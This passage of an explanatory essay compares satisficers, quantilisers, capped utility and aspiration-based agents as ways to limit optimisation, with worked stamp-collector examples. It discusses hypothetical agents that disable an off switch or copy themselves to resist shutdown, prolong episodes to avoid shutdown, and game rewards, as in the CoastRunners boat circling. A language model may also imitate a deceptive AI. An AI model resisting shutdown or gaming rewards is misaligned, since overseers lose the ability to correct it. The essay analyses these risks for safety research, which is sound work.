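A designer could combine the two parameters by setting both a threshold and a minimum for q. If the acceptable plans make up at least, say, a tenth of the base distribution, the agent draws from them. Otherwise, it ignores the threshold and quantilises with q = 0.10. No plan can then become more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution. In the second row of the table, this agent would sometimes settle for the larger order, which averages 96 stamps, and would seize the factories with probability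 0.10 instead of 0.20.

### Using both caps

Capping expected utility still allows the agent to choose the lottery, while capping the utility of each outcome makes the agent pursue certainty of reaching the cap. Quantilising by capped utility partly avoids both problems.

With a cap of 100 on each outcome, the ranking from best to worst is E, C, B, A, D. A quantiliser with q = 0.20 takes all of E (0.01) and C (0.15), and the remaining 0.04 from B, the ordinary order. The next table compares it with a quantiliser with the same q that ranks plans by E[U].

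| Ranked by | B | C | D | E | Average capped utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[U] | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 76.6 |
| E[min(U, 100)] | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.05 | 94.2 |

The only change is that the ordinary order replaces the lottery, which raises the chance of getting at least 100 stamps from about 77 to 94 per cent. The chance of a seizure stays the same because the factories rank first by either score.

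A satisficer can use the same ranking. It caps each outcome at 100 stamps and accepts any plan whose average capped outcome reaches a second threshold. If that threshold is 90, it accepts the ordinary order, the larger order and the factories. These plans make up 0.46 of the base distribution, so this agent is a quantiliser with q = 0.46. It places the ordinary order about 65 per cent of the time and the larger order about 33 per cent, and seizes the factories about 2 per cent of the time. This quantiliser had the best guarantee in the previous section when the trusted person's hidden harm averaged 10.

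The second threshold has to be low enough to allow for ordinary failures. At 95, the ordinary order drops out and q falls to 0.16. Above 95, only the factories remain. A designer who demands almost complete certainty therefore gets the same agent as one who caps each outcome and uses no second threshold.

### The threshold hidden inside a quantiliser

A threshold also appears in a formula for the quantiliser's average score. Let s be the score of a plan, let t be any number, and let E₀ stand for an average under the base distribution. The formula is

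quantiliser's average score = minimum over t of { t + (1/q) × E₀[max(s − t, 0)] }.

The quantity max(s − t, 0) is the plan's excess, the amount by which its score exceeds t.

The formula follows from applying the bound on hidden costs to a plan's excess over t. The bound applies because the excess is never negative, so the quantiliser's average excess is at most 1/q times the average excess under the base distribution. A plan's score is never more than t plus its excess, so every value of t gives an upper limit on the quantiliser's average score.

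The quantiliser reaches this limit when t equals its threshold. It then chooses each plan above t as often as the bound allows and never chooses a plan below t, so both steps in deriving the limit are exact. The smallest of the upper limits is therefore the quantiliser's actual average.

With q = 0.20 and t = 114, only the lottery and the factories exceed t. Their average excess under the base distribution is

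0.04 × (200 − 114) + 0.01 × (999,000 − 114) = 3.44 + 9,988.86 = 9,992.3.

Multiplying by five and adding 114 gives 50,075.5. Calculating the quantiliser's average directly gives the same result, 0.75 × 114 + 0.20 × 200 + 0.05 × 999,000 = 50,075.5. Other values of t can give higher limits, such as 50,135.5 at t = 50 and 50,140 at t = 200.

Any t from 90 to 114 gives the same minimum. These are also the thresholds that turn a satisficer into the quantiliser with q = 0.20, except for 90 itself, where the ordinary order would just be acceptable. This is no coincidence, because an excess over t is the part of the score that a cap at t would remove:

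max(s − t, 0) = s − min(s, t).

When s is a plan's expected utility, min(s, t) is that expected utility capped at t. Raising t by one stamp adds 1 to the first term of the formula and reduces the second term by 1/q times the share of the base distribution that scores above t. The two effects cancel when that share equals q, so choosing either q or the cap determines the other.

The correspondence is looser when q falls in a gap. For q = 0.10, the minimum is 100,037, attained only at t = 114. But a satisficer with a threshold of 114 accepts all of the larger order and has q = 0.20. The formula gives the right threshold and average score, but not how much of the boundary plan to accept.

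Mathematicians who study financial risk use the same formula. *Risk and Utility in the Duality Framework of Convex Analysis* (Rockafellar, 2018) gives it for the superquantile, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 per cent. A quantiliser's average score is the superquantile of the scores under the base distribution, averaging the highest scores instead of the largest losses.

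Rockafellar also describes the superquantile as the highest average loss under any probability distribution that makes no set of outcomes more than a fixed number of times as likely as before. For the worst 5 per cent, that number is 20, which is also the limit for a quantiliser with q = 0.05. A bank uses the altered distribution to calculate how bad its losses could be if its probabilities were wrong in the worst possible way. The quantiliser draws its plan from the altered distribution, so if the score is wrong, it has selected for that worst case.

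### Filtering a generative model

The search that draws plans until one is acceptable needs a source of plans. A generative model is an obvious candidate, since it learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Jermyn's forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes training a language model on human writing and giving it a prompt in which someone says they are a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by their description of how they intend to do it. The model's continuations then serve as the base distribution. One risk is that the model writes as someone who wrongly considers themselves good, since that also fits the prompt.

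Jermyn doubts that quantilising adds much to such a model. A single sample is about as capable and as safe as a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Asking for an "extremely capable" person improves the results but adds some danger. For example, the model might write as a brilliant biologist whose invention unintentionally makes engineered pandemics more likely.

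If many samples are drawn and only the best is kept, the model might produce the work of a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or of a real one on the best day of their life. It might also write as a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn distinguishes two dangers of rarer samples. They weaken the guarantee relative to ordinary human behaviour, and they are more likely to come from a very capable or non-human character.

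Quantilising also takes a lot of compute. Ten bits of selection require about 1,024 samples, and each further bit doubles that number. Jermyn suspects that a developer would gain more by using a larger model and training it for longer.

A commenter replied that quantilisers are meant to be safer than systems that don't stay close to human behaviour, not to make generative models safer. The commenter limited this to cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering, and was more worried that the training distribution might be unsafe. To reduce computation, the commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered samples so that it could produce good ones directly.

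The safety guarantee depends only on the *average* hidden cost under the base distribution, so an action can have an enormous cost if the model is sufficiently unlikely to produce it. The guarantee therefore doesn't need an upper limit on the hidden cost of each action, although another commenter said it did and Jermyn doubted that useful limits exist. The condition on the average is still demanding for a language model, because nobody can measure the probability of a very rare continuation from a few thousand samples.

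Making a quantiliser is easier if the training data includes rewards, as with recordings of people playing the video game Breakout. A third commenter pointed out that the developer can ask the model for a game whose reward is in the top 5 per cent of those already observed. If the model has learned the distribution correctly, the result is a quantiliser with q = 0.05. Asking for a game with at least 300 points instead would produce a satisficer that draws from the base distribution. The two requests are the same if 300 points is the cutoff for the top 5 per cent. If no recorded game reached 300 points, the model has no examples for the second request, and the bound does not limit what the model will do.

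The same commenter proposed feeding the model's outputs back into its training data, so that the observed rewards and their top 5 per cent rise over time. The developer could keep asking for the work of a fairly good biologist, and the quality of that work would gradually improve. Jermyn thought this might avoid a sudden jump to imitating a deceptive AI, but did not find it very comforting, because a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model. The cost bound partly supports this worry. In the extreme case where each round trains only on the top 5 per cent of the previous round's outputs, a plan can become 400 times as likely as it was for people after two rounds, and 8,000 times after three.

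### Do satisficers and quantilisers seek power?

The previous section gave the simplest case of a theorem about power-seeking by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, which covers both satisficers and quantilisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* defines a satisficer as an agent that chooses with equal probability among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold. Its quantiliser has a uniform base distribution, which gives every option the same probability. Under these definitions, the satisficer is a special case of the quantiliser whenever at least one option reaches the threshold, because it draws from the base distribution restricted to the options that do.

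The theorem compares two sets of options, A and B, within a finite set of everything the agent can bring about. B must contain n copies of A, which means that there are n ways of swapping outcome labels that each turn A into a different part of B. Each swap must leave the whole set of options and the other copies unchanged. Of all the ways to rearrange the agent's utilities among the outcomes, at least n times as many make the agent more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A.

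In the Pac-Man example, A is the outcome in which a ghost eats Pac-Man, and B contains the two outcomes in which he survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three utilities are 10, 5 and 0, and a satisficer accepts any outcome with a utility of at least 3. In two of the six arrangements, the ghost outcome has utility 0 and Pac-Man always survives. In the other four, the ghost outcome and one fruit outcome are acceptable, and Pac-Man survives half the time, so death is never more likely than survival.

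The proof applies to any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities and not on their labels, however hard the agent optimises. It therefore also covers agents that *minimise* utility. In the Pac-Man example, any such rule picks each of the three outcomes equally often on average over the six arrangements, so the agent dies a third of the time, as it would if it picked an outcome at random.

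A base distribution that favours some options over others breaks this symmetry. Suppose an agent can shut down when asked, disable its off switch, or copy itself to another computer. The base distribution gives these options probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and their utilities are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability that each agent shuts down. Each row covers two of the six possible orders, and both satisficers have a threshold of 3.

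| Utility of shutting down | Maximiser | Satisficer, equal chances | Satisficer, base distribution | Quantiliser, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |

The first two agents behave as the theorem predicts. The maximiser resists shutdown in four of the six arrangements. The satisficer with equal chances favours resistance in two and is equally likely to resist or shut down in the other four. The theorem doesn't cover the other two agents because their base distribution distinguishes between the options. The satisficer that draws from the base distribution favours shutting down in four arrangements, and the quantiliser favours it in all six.

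The last row shows again how fixing a threshold differs from fixing q. If shutting down falls below the threshold, the satisficer has only the two forms of resistance left, so its implied q drops to 0.02 and it resists every time. The quantiliser draws from the top half of the base distribution. Resistance makes up only 2 per cent of the base distribution, so the quantiliser nearly always shuts down, even though it gives shutting down the lowest score. If its q were as small as 0.02, it would also resist every time.

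Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge several limits to their theorem. It concerns how many possible utility functions are dangerous, and doesn't show that anyone will build an agent with one of them. They also say that it raises no concern if the AI shares human interests, and doesn't apply if changing the agent's goal wouldn't change its choices. They don't yet see how to extend it to settings with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines this theorem and several others, and thinks they establish less about existential risk than people have assumed.

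The agents in the table choose only once, so the table doesn't show whether they would keep their decision rule. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantiliser has no special reason to preserve quantilisation when it improves itself or builds new agents. By the proof at the start of this section, the same is true of a satisficer that draws from the base distribution. The cost bound limits how often either agent builds a maximiser, but not what the maximiser does afterwards.

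## Aiming for a range or an exact target

A satisficer never rejects a plan for scoring too well, so if it accepts any plan, it accepts seizing the factories (plan E). A designer can change this by adding an upper limit. If a plan must average between 90 and 120 stamps, the ordinary order (plan B, averaging 90) and the larger order (plan C, averaging 114) are acceptable. The small purchase (plan A) averages too few stamps, and the lottery gamble (plan D) and seizing the factories average too many.

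### The doubly bounded satisficer

In his 2017 post on non-maximisers, Armstrong called this kind of agent a doubly bounded satisficer. It tries to keep its expected utility between two limits. An ordinary satisficer may rewrite itself as a maximiser (plan F in the earlier example), because the result clears its threshold. A doubly bounded satisficer would not, because plan F averages about 999,000 stamps, which is above its upper limit. It would not turn itself into a stamp minimiser either, because that would fall short of its lower limit of 90.

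Armstrong claims only that the agent doesn't become a maximiser directly. If it could predict every outcome with certainty, it could become a maximiser of a different function, worth 1 when the utility lands inside the range and 0 otherwise. In an uncertain world, this successor would keep trying to make success more certain, as an agent with capped utility does. The original agent could still approve of the successor, since its average utility would probably lie within the range.

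To show how the agent behaves under uncertainty, Armstrong has it wait for two numbers, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and then choose one of them as its utility. What it does depends on the target:

- For an average very close to 1/2, it can choose between the numbers at random.
- For an average very close to 2/3, it has to take the higher number nearly every time, so it behaves like a maximiser. This is a coincidence, because 2/3 happens to be the highest average possible.
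- For an average of 19/48, Armstrong suggests taking the higher number when both exceed 1/2 and choosing at random otherwise.

The third case contains an arithmetic error. Its policy averages 25/48, since taking the higher number can only raise the average above 1/2. To reach 19/48, the agent could take the lower number five times in eight and choose at random the rest of the time. Armstrong's point still holds, because no natural utility function would make a maximiser follow either policy.

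The agent may also prefer not to know things. Suppose the stamp collector's only option is to order from a dealer who will send either 50 or 150 stamps, with equal probability. The expected number is 100, which is acceptable. If the collector learns beforehand that the dealer will send 50, it no longer has an acceptable option. Armstrong notes that information can't hurt an agent that can rewrite itself first, because it can become an agent that ignores the information.

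Avoiding information makes even more sense if the acceptable range has a gap. An agent that accepts only averages of 50 to 60 or 110 to 120 would accept plan A or plan C, but it would reject a coin toss between them, which averages 82.

The upper limit excludes extreme plans only if they bring in too many stamps. Robbing a dealer of exactly 100 stamps falls within the range of 90 to 120, and so does buying 100 stamps and then hiring an army to guard them. A doubly bounded satisficer therefore needs a tie-breaking rule as much as an ordinary satisficer does.

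### The same bound without the same behaviour

Suppose the agent breaks the tie by drawing from the base distribution. Plans B and C have base probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, a total of 0.45, so the agent takes B with probability 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67 and C with probability 0.33. No plan becomes more than 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times as likely as for the trusted person. A quantiliser with q = 0.45 has the same bound on expected harm, but it chooses differently.

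| Agent | B | C | D | E | Average capped utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of 90 to 120 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Quantiliser ranking by E[U] | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.089 | 0.022 | 84.1 |
| Quantiliser ranking by E[min(U, 100)] | 0.644 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.022 | 91.9 |

No choice of q makes either quantiliser match the first row, because seizing the factories ranks first by both scores and a quantiliser therefore does it with a probability of at least 0.01. The range rule has the quantiliser's guarantee but isn't a quantiliser for either score. It is a quantiliser for a score that gives 1 to every plan inside the range and 0 to the rest, since restricting the base distribution to the top-scoring plans always produces a quantiliser.

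The guarantee depends on how much of the base distribution falls inside the range. With a range of 190 to 210, only the lottery qualifies, and the agent takes it 25 times as often as the trusted person does.

### Why quantilisers keep their highest-scoring plans

A quantiliser keeps the plans at the very top of the ranking, which seems odd if the worst plans are likely to be there. The forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* asks why the agent shouldn't sample between the 90th and the 99th percentile, or simply take the plan at the 99th. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggested sampling between the 85th and the 95th percentile, because the plans with the most extreme scores often don't have the most real value. Someone replied that this wouldn't help much in practice, since the lower band would usually contain bad plans too.

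The optimality theorem, which Carey restates from Taylor's paper, assumes nothing about where the hidden costs lie. Without such an assumption, excluding the highest-scoring plans has a drawback and no benefit. The band from the 90th to the 99th percentile makes up 9 per cent of the base distribution, so sampling only from it makes its plans 11.1 times as likely, compared with 10 times for the whole top tenth. Extending the band down to the 89th percentile restores the factor of 10, but replaces the top 1 per cent of plans with lower-scoring ones.

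The loss can be small, however. In the table, the only difference between the range rule and the quantiliser that ranks by capped utility is that the quantiliser moves a probability of 0.022 from the ordinary order to the factories. The factories score 99.9 and the order scores 90, so the quantiliser gains 0.022 × 9.9, or about 0.22 stamps on average.

The same comparison shows what a designer must believe for the cut to be worthwhile. Let the hidden costs of the two plans be h(E) and h(B), in the same units as the score. Replacing the factories with the ordinary order improves the true result exactly when

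h(E) − h(B) > 99.9 − 90 = 9.9.

In general, an agent should choose a lower-scoring plan over a higher-scoring one if the higher-scoring plan's extra hidden harm exceeds its extra score. A designer who knows that seizing factories is much more harmful than ordering stamps should therefore exclude the top-scoring plans. The designer doesn't need to know exactly how large the harm is, only that it is concentrated in those plans. With a sensible score and a trustworthy base distribution, excluding them would probably make an agent safer, but nobody can prove this without some such assumption about where the harm is concentrated.

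According to one answer to the forum question, the cut is acceptable when most of the danger comes from very unusual plans around the 99.99th percentile and a plan at the 99th percentile is good enough, as in stacking blocks. It works less well for curing cancer, which needs a plan that people would hardly ever choose.

### Knowing where the score goes wrong

Another answer in the discussion assumes that a plan's score is its true value plus a random error, and that the designer knows how both are distributed. If the errors are usually small but occasionally enormous, a moderately high score is good evidence of a good plan, while an extremely high score is probably due to a large error. The best estimate of the true value then rises with the score up to some point and falls afterwards. The designer can calculate which percentile is best, and the agent should take the plan at that percentile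 rather than drawing one at random.

This result depends on the shape of the errors. If true values and errors are independent and both follow bell curves, the best estimate of the true value keeps rising with the score, so the top-scoring plan remains the best choice. According to the same answer, slight errors in the designer's beliefs about the distributions, especially that of the true value, can shift the best percentile a great deal. *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, from a group at the research programme AI Safety Camp, states that maximising expected true utility is always optimal if the designer has well-calibrated beliefs about it. Random choice is useful when the designer doesn't have such beliefs.

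*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a forum post, considers an intermediate case in which the agent has a spread of possible true values for each plan instead of a single score. Tests on plans from the base distribution show that, on average, the true values are not too surprising given those spreads. Once a constant is added to keep surprise from being negative, the cost bound applies to it like any other cost. An agent that makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution can therefore bound its average surprise. It considers every true utility function compatible with that bound and chooses the distribution of plans with the highest worst-case average utility.

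If the tests instead limit the average distance between score and true value, the best distribution is always a quantiliser. With the limit on surprise, the best distribution sometimes omits the top plans because their estimates are too noisy. A large error is less surprising where the spread is wide, so the worst case can put large errors there while adding little surprise. Under the limit on distance, an error of 50 stamps counts the same for every plan.

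The post also extends q to agents that reduce a plan's probability without excluding it. Such an agent multiplies each plan's base probability by a weight. Its q is the average weight under the base distribution divided by the largest weight. Suppose plans B and C have a weight of 1, seizing the factories has 0.1, and the other plans have 0. The average weight is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.001 = 0.451, so q is 0.451 and the cost bound is again about 2.2. The agent seizes the factories with probability 0.001/0.451, or about 0.002, which is a tenth of the quantiliser's probability.

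A commenter on the post objected that almost any method of restraining an agent is optimal for *some* worst-case problem, so what matters is which problem designers face. The author agreed, and argued that the right problem is avoiding selection for upward errors in the score. Whether it is depends on the tests, because a limit on average surprise does little to limit the surprise from plans that rarely appear in them.

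### Hitting a target exactly

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, builds agents that aim for ranges or targets, which it calls aspirations, instead of maximising an objective. For example, a system managing the climate might be tasked with keeping global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP. The team distinguishes this from satisficing, where more of the measured quantity is still assumed to be better but the agent stops early.

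In the simplest version, the agent must make its expected total equal to one number. Suppose the stamp collector's target is 100. No single plan has that expected total, but some mixtures do. If it places the larger order with probability p and the ordinary order otherwise, it needs 114p + 90(1 − p) = 100, so p is about 0.417. It could also seize the factories with probability p and make the small purchase otherwise. Then 999,000p + 50(1 − p) = 100, so p is about 0.00005.

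| | Mixing B and C | Mixing A and E |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of stamps | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of at least 100 stamps | 92.1% | 0.005% |
| Standard deviation in stamps | 31 | 7,071 |
| Largest increase over a base probability | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |

The second mixture meets the target, but it nearly always yields 50 stamps, and about once in 20,000 decisions the agent seizes the factories. Heitzig's team describes a climate version of this problem, in which an agent that must restore the pre-industrial average temperature randomises between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect.

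An exact target does limit how often an agent can choose plans that score far above it. Every plan other than seizing the factories averages at least 50 stamps, so an agent that averages 100 can't seize them with a probability above 0.00005. This limit doesn't need a base distribution. But it is weaker for plans closer to the target, allowing the lottery up to a third of the time, and it doesn't restrict a robbery that brings exactly 100 stamps.

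The last row of the table shows that the sensible mixture doesn't necessarily have the lower cost bound. The second mixture has the smaller factor because the trusted person's 1 per cent chance of seizing the factories is unrealistically high. If the person seized them once in a billion decisions, the agent would do so about 50,000 times as often.

### The guarantee over several steps

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) extends the idea to tasks with several steps and several measured quantities. In one example, an agent has to buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges in any combination, for at most one euro each. The set of acceptable combinations of averages must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

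The expected totals are guaranteed to fall within this set. This guarantee requires an accurate model of the environment, a finite number of states that the agent can never revisit, and at least one policy that meets the goal. It covers only averages, so an individual run can still fall outside the set.

With one quantity, the agent first works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it can achieve from each state. Any target between the two is feasible, because the agent can mix the policies that produce them. It then moves forwards, setting a new feasible target after each step. If it needs 100 stamps over two days and can buy up to 80 a day, any purchase between 20 and 80 on the first day keeps the target feasible. When chance affects a step, the agent sets a target for each possible result so that the expected total still equals the original target.

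At each step, the agent chooses one candidate action freely. If this action would take it above or below the target, it chooses a second candidate to bring the average back to the target, and gives the first as much probability as the target allows. If the collector's free choice is plan B, it could balance this with the larger order, the lottery or the factories, so the target doesn't settle the most important decision.

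### Choosing among the policies that qualify

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing the candidates. One is to keep the variance of the total low, which favours mixing the two orders over mixing the small purchase with the factories. Another is to avoid states with high "disordering potential", meaning states from which the agent could make the world's future very unpredictable if it tried to or if something inside it failed.

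A third criterion is similarity to a default policy, perhaps one learned from people. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of how much more likely the agent is than the default policy to take each action. For the stamp collector, the divergence is about 0.81 for the two orders and 0.69 for the small purchase with the factories, so the criterion wrongly favours the second mixture. It would still do so if the trusted person seized the factories only once in a billion decisions, because the average weights that large increase in probability by the agent's own probability of seizing them, which is only 0.00005.

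Minimising variance can also go wrong, because a robbery that is certain to bring exactly 100 stamps has zero variance. Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting any one of their safety criteria determine the action alone. They suggest that the agent add the criteria into a single penalty and choose at random, with lower-penalty actions more likely. As with quantilising, the reason is that a random adequate action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. However, a member of Heitzig's team has argued elsewhere that unsafe ways of meeting a goal may not be rare enough for chance alone to avoid them, which is why the team also wants explicit safety criteria.

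Designers can also tighten the goal itself. Dima and colleagues let the measured quantities be probabilities of events, with a minimum for desirable events and a maximum for undesirable ones. If the collector must average 100 stamps *and* have at least a 90 per cent chance of getting 100 or more, the two orders still qualify, but the small purchase with the factories doesn't. A maximum probability of robbery would exclude most robberies, but only if the designer anticipated robbery.

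An agent whose range extends up to the highest achievable total starts out as a satisficer. In Dima and colleagues' algorithm, the range can shrink as the task proceeds, so the agent may later reject the highest totals. For this reason, they say that quantilisation isn't a special case of their method. With a single quantity, however, they can make the agent behave like a quantiliser by changing how the range carries over between steps.

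One critic of the project thought that the main danger was conflict between goals, not maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still decide that the surest way to get them is to remove the people who could switch it off. The team replied that an AI should refuse a task that conflicts so badly with what other people want. The team added that it was exploring aspirations as a potentially necessary ingredient of safety, not as a complete solution. Whatever mechanism decides which tasks to refuse would then have to solve the difficult part of the problem.

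### A return to maximising, softly

Heitzig's more recent work gives the agent an objective again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes that an AI should increase people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without trying to learn which goals they have. Its measure of this power favours reliable options. With the suggested settings, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has one bit of power, while one who can only choose between two coin tosses has none. The measure also gives more weight to people who have little power.

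The agent maximises this measure only "softly", meaning that better actions are more likely but not certain. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the probability of an action is proportional to a score raised to a power β. If one action scores twice as high as another, it is twice as likely when β is 1 and 32 times as likely when β is 5. Unlike an agent with an aspiration, this agent has no upper limit above which an action is too good to accept. It also lacks a quantiliser's base distribution of trusted actions, so the probability of a rare and harmful action depends on how highly it scores.

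## Repeated decisions: when a cap or a quantile is applied again and again

Most of the comparisons so far concern an agent that chooses once. In a longer task, the agent can act on what it learns along the way, so two rules that agree in a single decision may stop agreeing.

Suppose the stamp collector caps expected utility at 100 and has a plan that brings 200 stamps if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Before the toss, the expected number of stamps is 100, so the plan gets the top score and the agent has no reason to look for a better one. If the coin lands tails, the expected number drops to 0, and an agent that applies its cap again will start looking for another way to get stamps.

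### Capping again after news arrives

Let I be what the agent learns, and let E[U | I] be its expected utility afterwards. On average, its capped score after the news lies between the scores that the two caps gave before it:

E[min(U, c)] ≤ E[min(E[U | I], c)] ≤ min(E[U], c).

Whatever the agent learns, capping each outcome never gives a higher score than capping the average. Averaging over what the agent might learn gives the first inequality. The second holds because the capped score after learning I is at most both E[U | I] and c, so its average is at most both E[U] and c.

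The middle term equals the right-hand one when the agent learns nothing from the news, and the left-hand one when the agent learns the outcome. For the coin plan, the average capped score falls from 100 to 50 when the coin lands. For an intermediate stage, suppose the organisers of the lottery gamble (plan D) first announce a shortlist of one ticket in ten, and a shortlisted ticket wins with probability 0.2. The gamble's capped score is 100 before any news, and averages 10 after the shortlist and 2 after the draw.

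An agent that keeps reapplying its cap therefore behaves more like an agent with capped utility. For example, suppose the satisficer that draws from the base distribution chooses again from the same plans whenever a plan brings nothing. If it chose only once, it would have a 76.6 per cent chance of getting at least 100 stamps. Instead it keeps trying until it has them, which raises its chance of seizing the factories at some point from 5 to about 6.5 per cent. It ends up pursuing certainty, as an agent with capped utility does, although it still buys lottery tickets along the way.

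The effect is much stronger if the agent predicts its own later choices. If the coin lands heads, the agent has 200 stamps and needs only 100, so it is indifferent between keeping the other 100 and giving them away. If it can't rely on keeping them, the coin plan brings only 100 stamps on heads, and the expected number of stamps before the toss is 50.

The same reasoning applies to every plan. If the agent may later discard everything above the cap, it has to count each outcome as min(U, c), so it scores a plan by E[min(U, c)]. In this worst case, an agent that caps expected utility behaves exactly like one that caps the utility of each outcome. With the original five plans, it would always seize the factories (plan E).

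This would not happen if a tie-breaking rule made the agent keep what it has, or if the agent committed to a whole policy before any news arrived, as Sally could on the game show. But if the coin lands tails, a committed agent might do nothing and accept having no stamps, because heads would have brought 200. A designer who wants the agent to try again after bad luck has to let it reapply the cap.

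### Capping each reward or the total

If an agent receives rewards step by step, the designer also has to decide whether to cap each reward or their sum. For example, one plan might give rewards of 30 and then 0, while another gives 10 and then 10.

| Payments | No cap | Cap of 10 on each step | Cap of 20 on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, then 0 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 10, then 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

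Without a cap, the agent prefers the first plan. A cap on each step's reward makes it prefer the second, because the cap removes most of a large reward unless the agent can spread it over several steps. A cap on the total reward makes the two plans tie.

Both caps apply before any averaging, so neither is a cap on expected utility. Armstrong's *Utility versus Reward function* helps explain how the caps are related. It defines a reward function on histories, which are sequences of actions and observations, and a utility function on whole worlds. If the agent knows how many steps it will take, every function of one kind has a counterpart of the other kind that leads a maximiser to choose the same policies. Adding up the rewards in each history gives a utility function. To turn utility into rewards, one can fix a reference policy and set the reward after each step to the change in the utility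 the agent would expect if it followed that policy from then on. These rewards add up to the final utility minus a constant.

A designer can therefore write the cap on the total as a reward for each step, equal to the increase in min(total so far, 20). The first plan then gets rewards of 20 and 0, and the second gets 10 and 10. A third step with an uncapped reward of 10 would add nothing under either plan, because the total has already reached 20. Each step's reward depends on the steps before it, which Armstrong's definition allows, whereas a cap on each step ignores them. The equivalence also extends the earlier proof about capped averages. No utility function of the stamps obtained can reproduce a cap on expected utility, so no scheme that rewards stamps over a fixed number of steps can either.

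If the task may go on for ever, reward functions and utility functions are only partly equivalent. Armstrong shows that every bounded reward function with discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, has an equivalent bounded utility function, but the reverse can fail. Suppose utility is 1 if the agent chooses one particular action at every step for ever, and 0 if it ever chooses the other. If the reference policy eventually chooses the other action, the expected utility under that policy is always 0. The rewards are changes in this expected utility, so they are all 0 too. They therefore don't favour choosing the first action for ever, although that would give a utility of 1.

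Even when the conversion works, a bounded utility function may require unbounded rewards. Suppose each step's reward counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. A stamp that arrives after 44 steps then needs a reward about 103 times as large to matter as much as one that arrives immediately, and this factor grows without limit as the delay increases.

### The motive to keep going

If the reward for each step is capped at 10, an agent that can earn 10 at every step earns 1,000 in 100 steps and 2,000 in 200, so it has a reason to prolong the episode and therefore to avoid a shutdown. Capping the total reward at 20 removes this reason once the agent is certain that it has earned 20. If it is unsure whether it has, it still has some reason to continue, as in Yudkowsky's car-painting example.

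Discounting limits the total but doesn't remove the agent's motive to avoid shutdown. If each step counts for 10 per cent less than the last, a stream of 10 per step is worth at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. But the agent discounts from its current step, so the future is again worth up to 100 at every step, and the agent loses as much from a shutdown at the thousandth step as at the first.

Carey mentions an example that shows why small rewards can be a problem. A reinforcement learner trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners maximised its score by circling to hit a single boost repeatedly, and never completed the race. Its gain came from repetition, so a cap on each step's reward wouldn't have changed its behaviour unless the cap was lower than the reward for one boost, and even then the agent might have kept circling for the smaller amount. A cap on the total reward could have removed the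 reason to keep circling, but it wouldn't have given the agent a reason to finish the race.

An agent can also have a motive to shorten the episode. In Carey's valley task, the car's true score loses 1 point at every step, so an agent that maximised the true score would try to finish quickly. An upper cap has no effect on these negative rewards. To remove all of the agent's influence over the number of steps, the designer would have to fix the length of the episode so that the agent can't change it.

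### Quantilising twice

The cost bound has a similar problem with repeated decisions. Taylor illustrates it with two independent games. In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility. The base distribution makes all numbers equally likely. The agent can quantilise with q = 0.125 in two ways.

If it quantilises the pair, it draws from the best eighth of all pairs of numbers, those with a total of at least 1.5. If it quantilises each game separately, it draws both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. A trusted person's numbers would both be in this range with probability 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64.

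Suppose all the hidden cost comes from pairs in which both numbers are at least 0.875. Quantilising the pair multiplies the expected cost by 8, while quantilising each game separately multiplies it by 64. With ten games, quantilising each separately could multiply it by as much as 8¹⁰, which is more than a billion.

The separate quantiliser scores higher, averaging a total of 1.875 against about 1.667 for the pair. A fair comparison gives both the same bound. Two separate draws with q ≈ 0.354 keep the overall factor at 8, since 0.354 × 0.354 ≈ 1/8, and they average about 1.646, only slightly less than quantilising the pair. A fixed bound restricts the agent much more when there are many decisions. To keep the overall factor at 10, the agent needs q ≈ 0.79 for each of ten decisions and q ≈ 0.998 for each of a thousand, at which point it hardly differs from the trusted person.

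### A target for the total

In a single decision, a satisficer that draws from the base distribution is a quantiliser, but this equivalence can also fail over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the satisficer needs a total of at least 1.5 in Taylor's two games. If it draws whole pairs until one reaches the target, it behaves exactly like the quantiliser that treats the pair as one decision, with a factor of 8.

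It could instead decide one step at a time. It can still reach the target after any first number of at least 0.5, so it draws from those numbers, then draws a second number large enough to reach the target. Each draw on its own is a quantiliser's draw. The first has an implied q of 0.5, but the implied q of the second depends on the first number. If the first number is 0.51, the second must be at least 0.99, so its implied q is 0.01.

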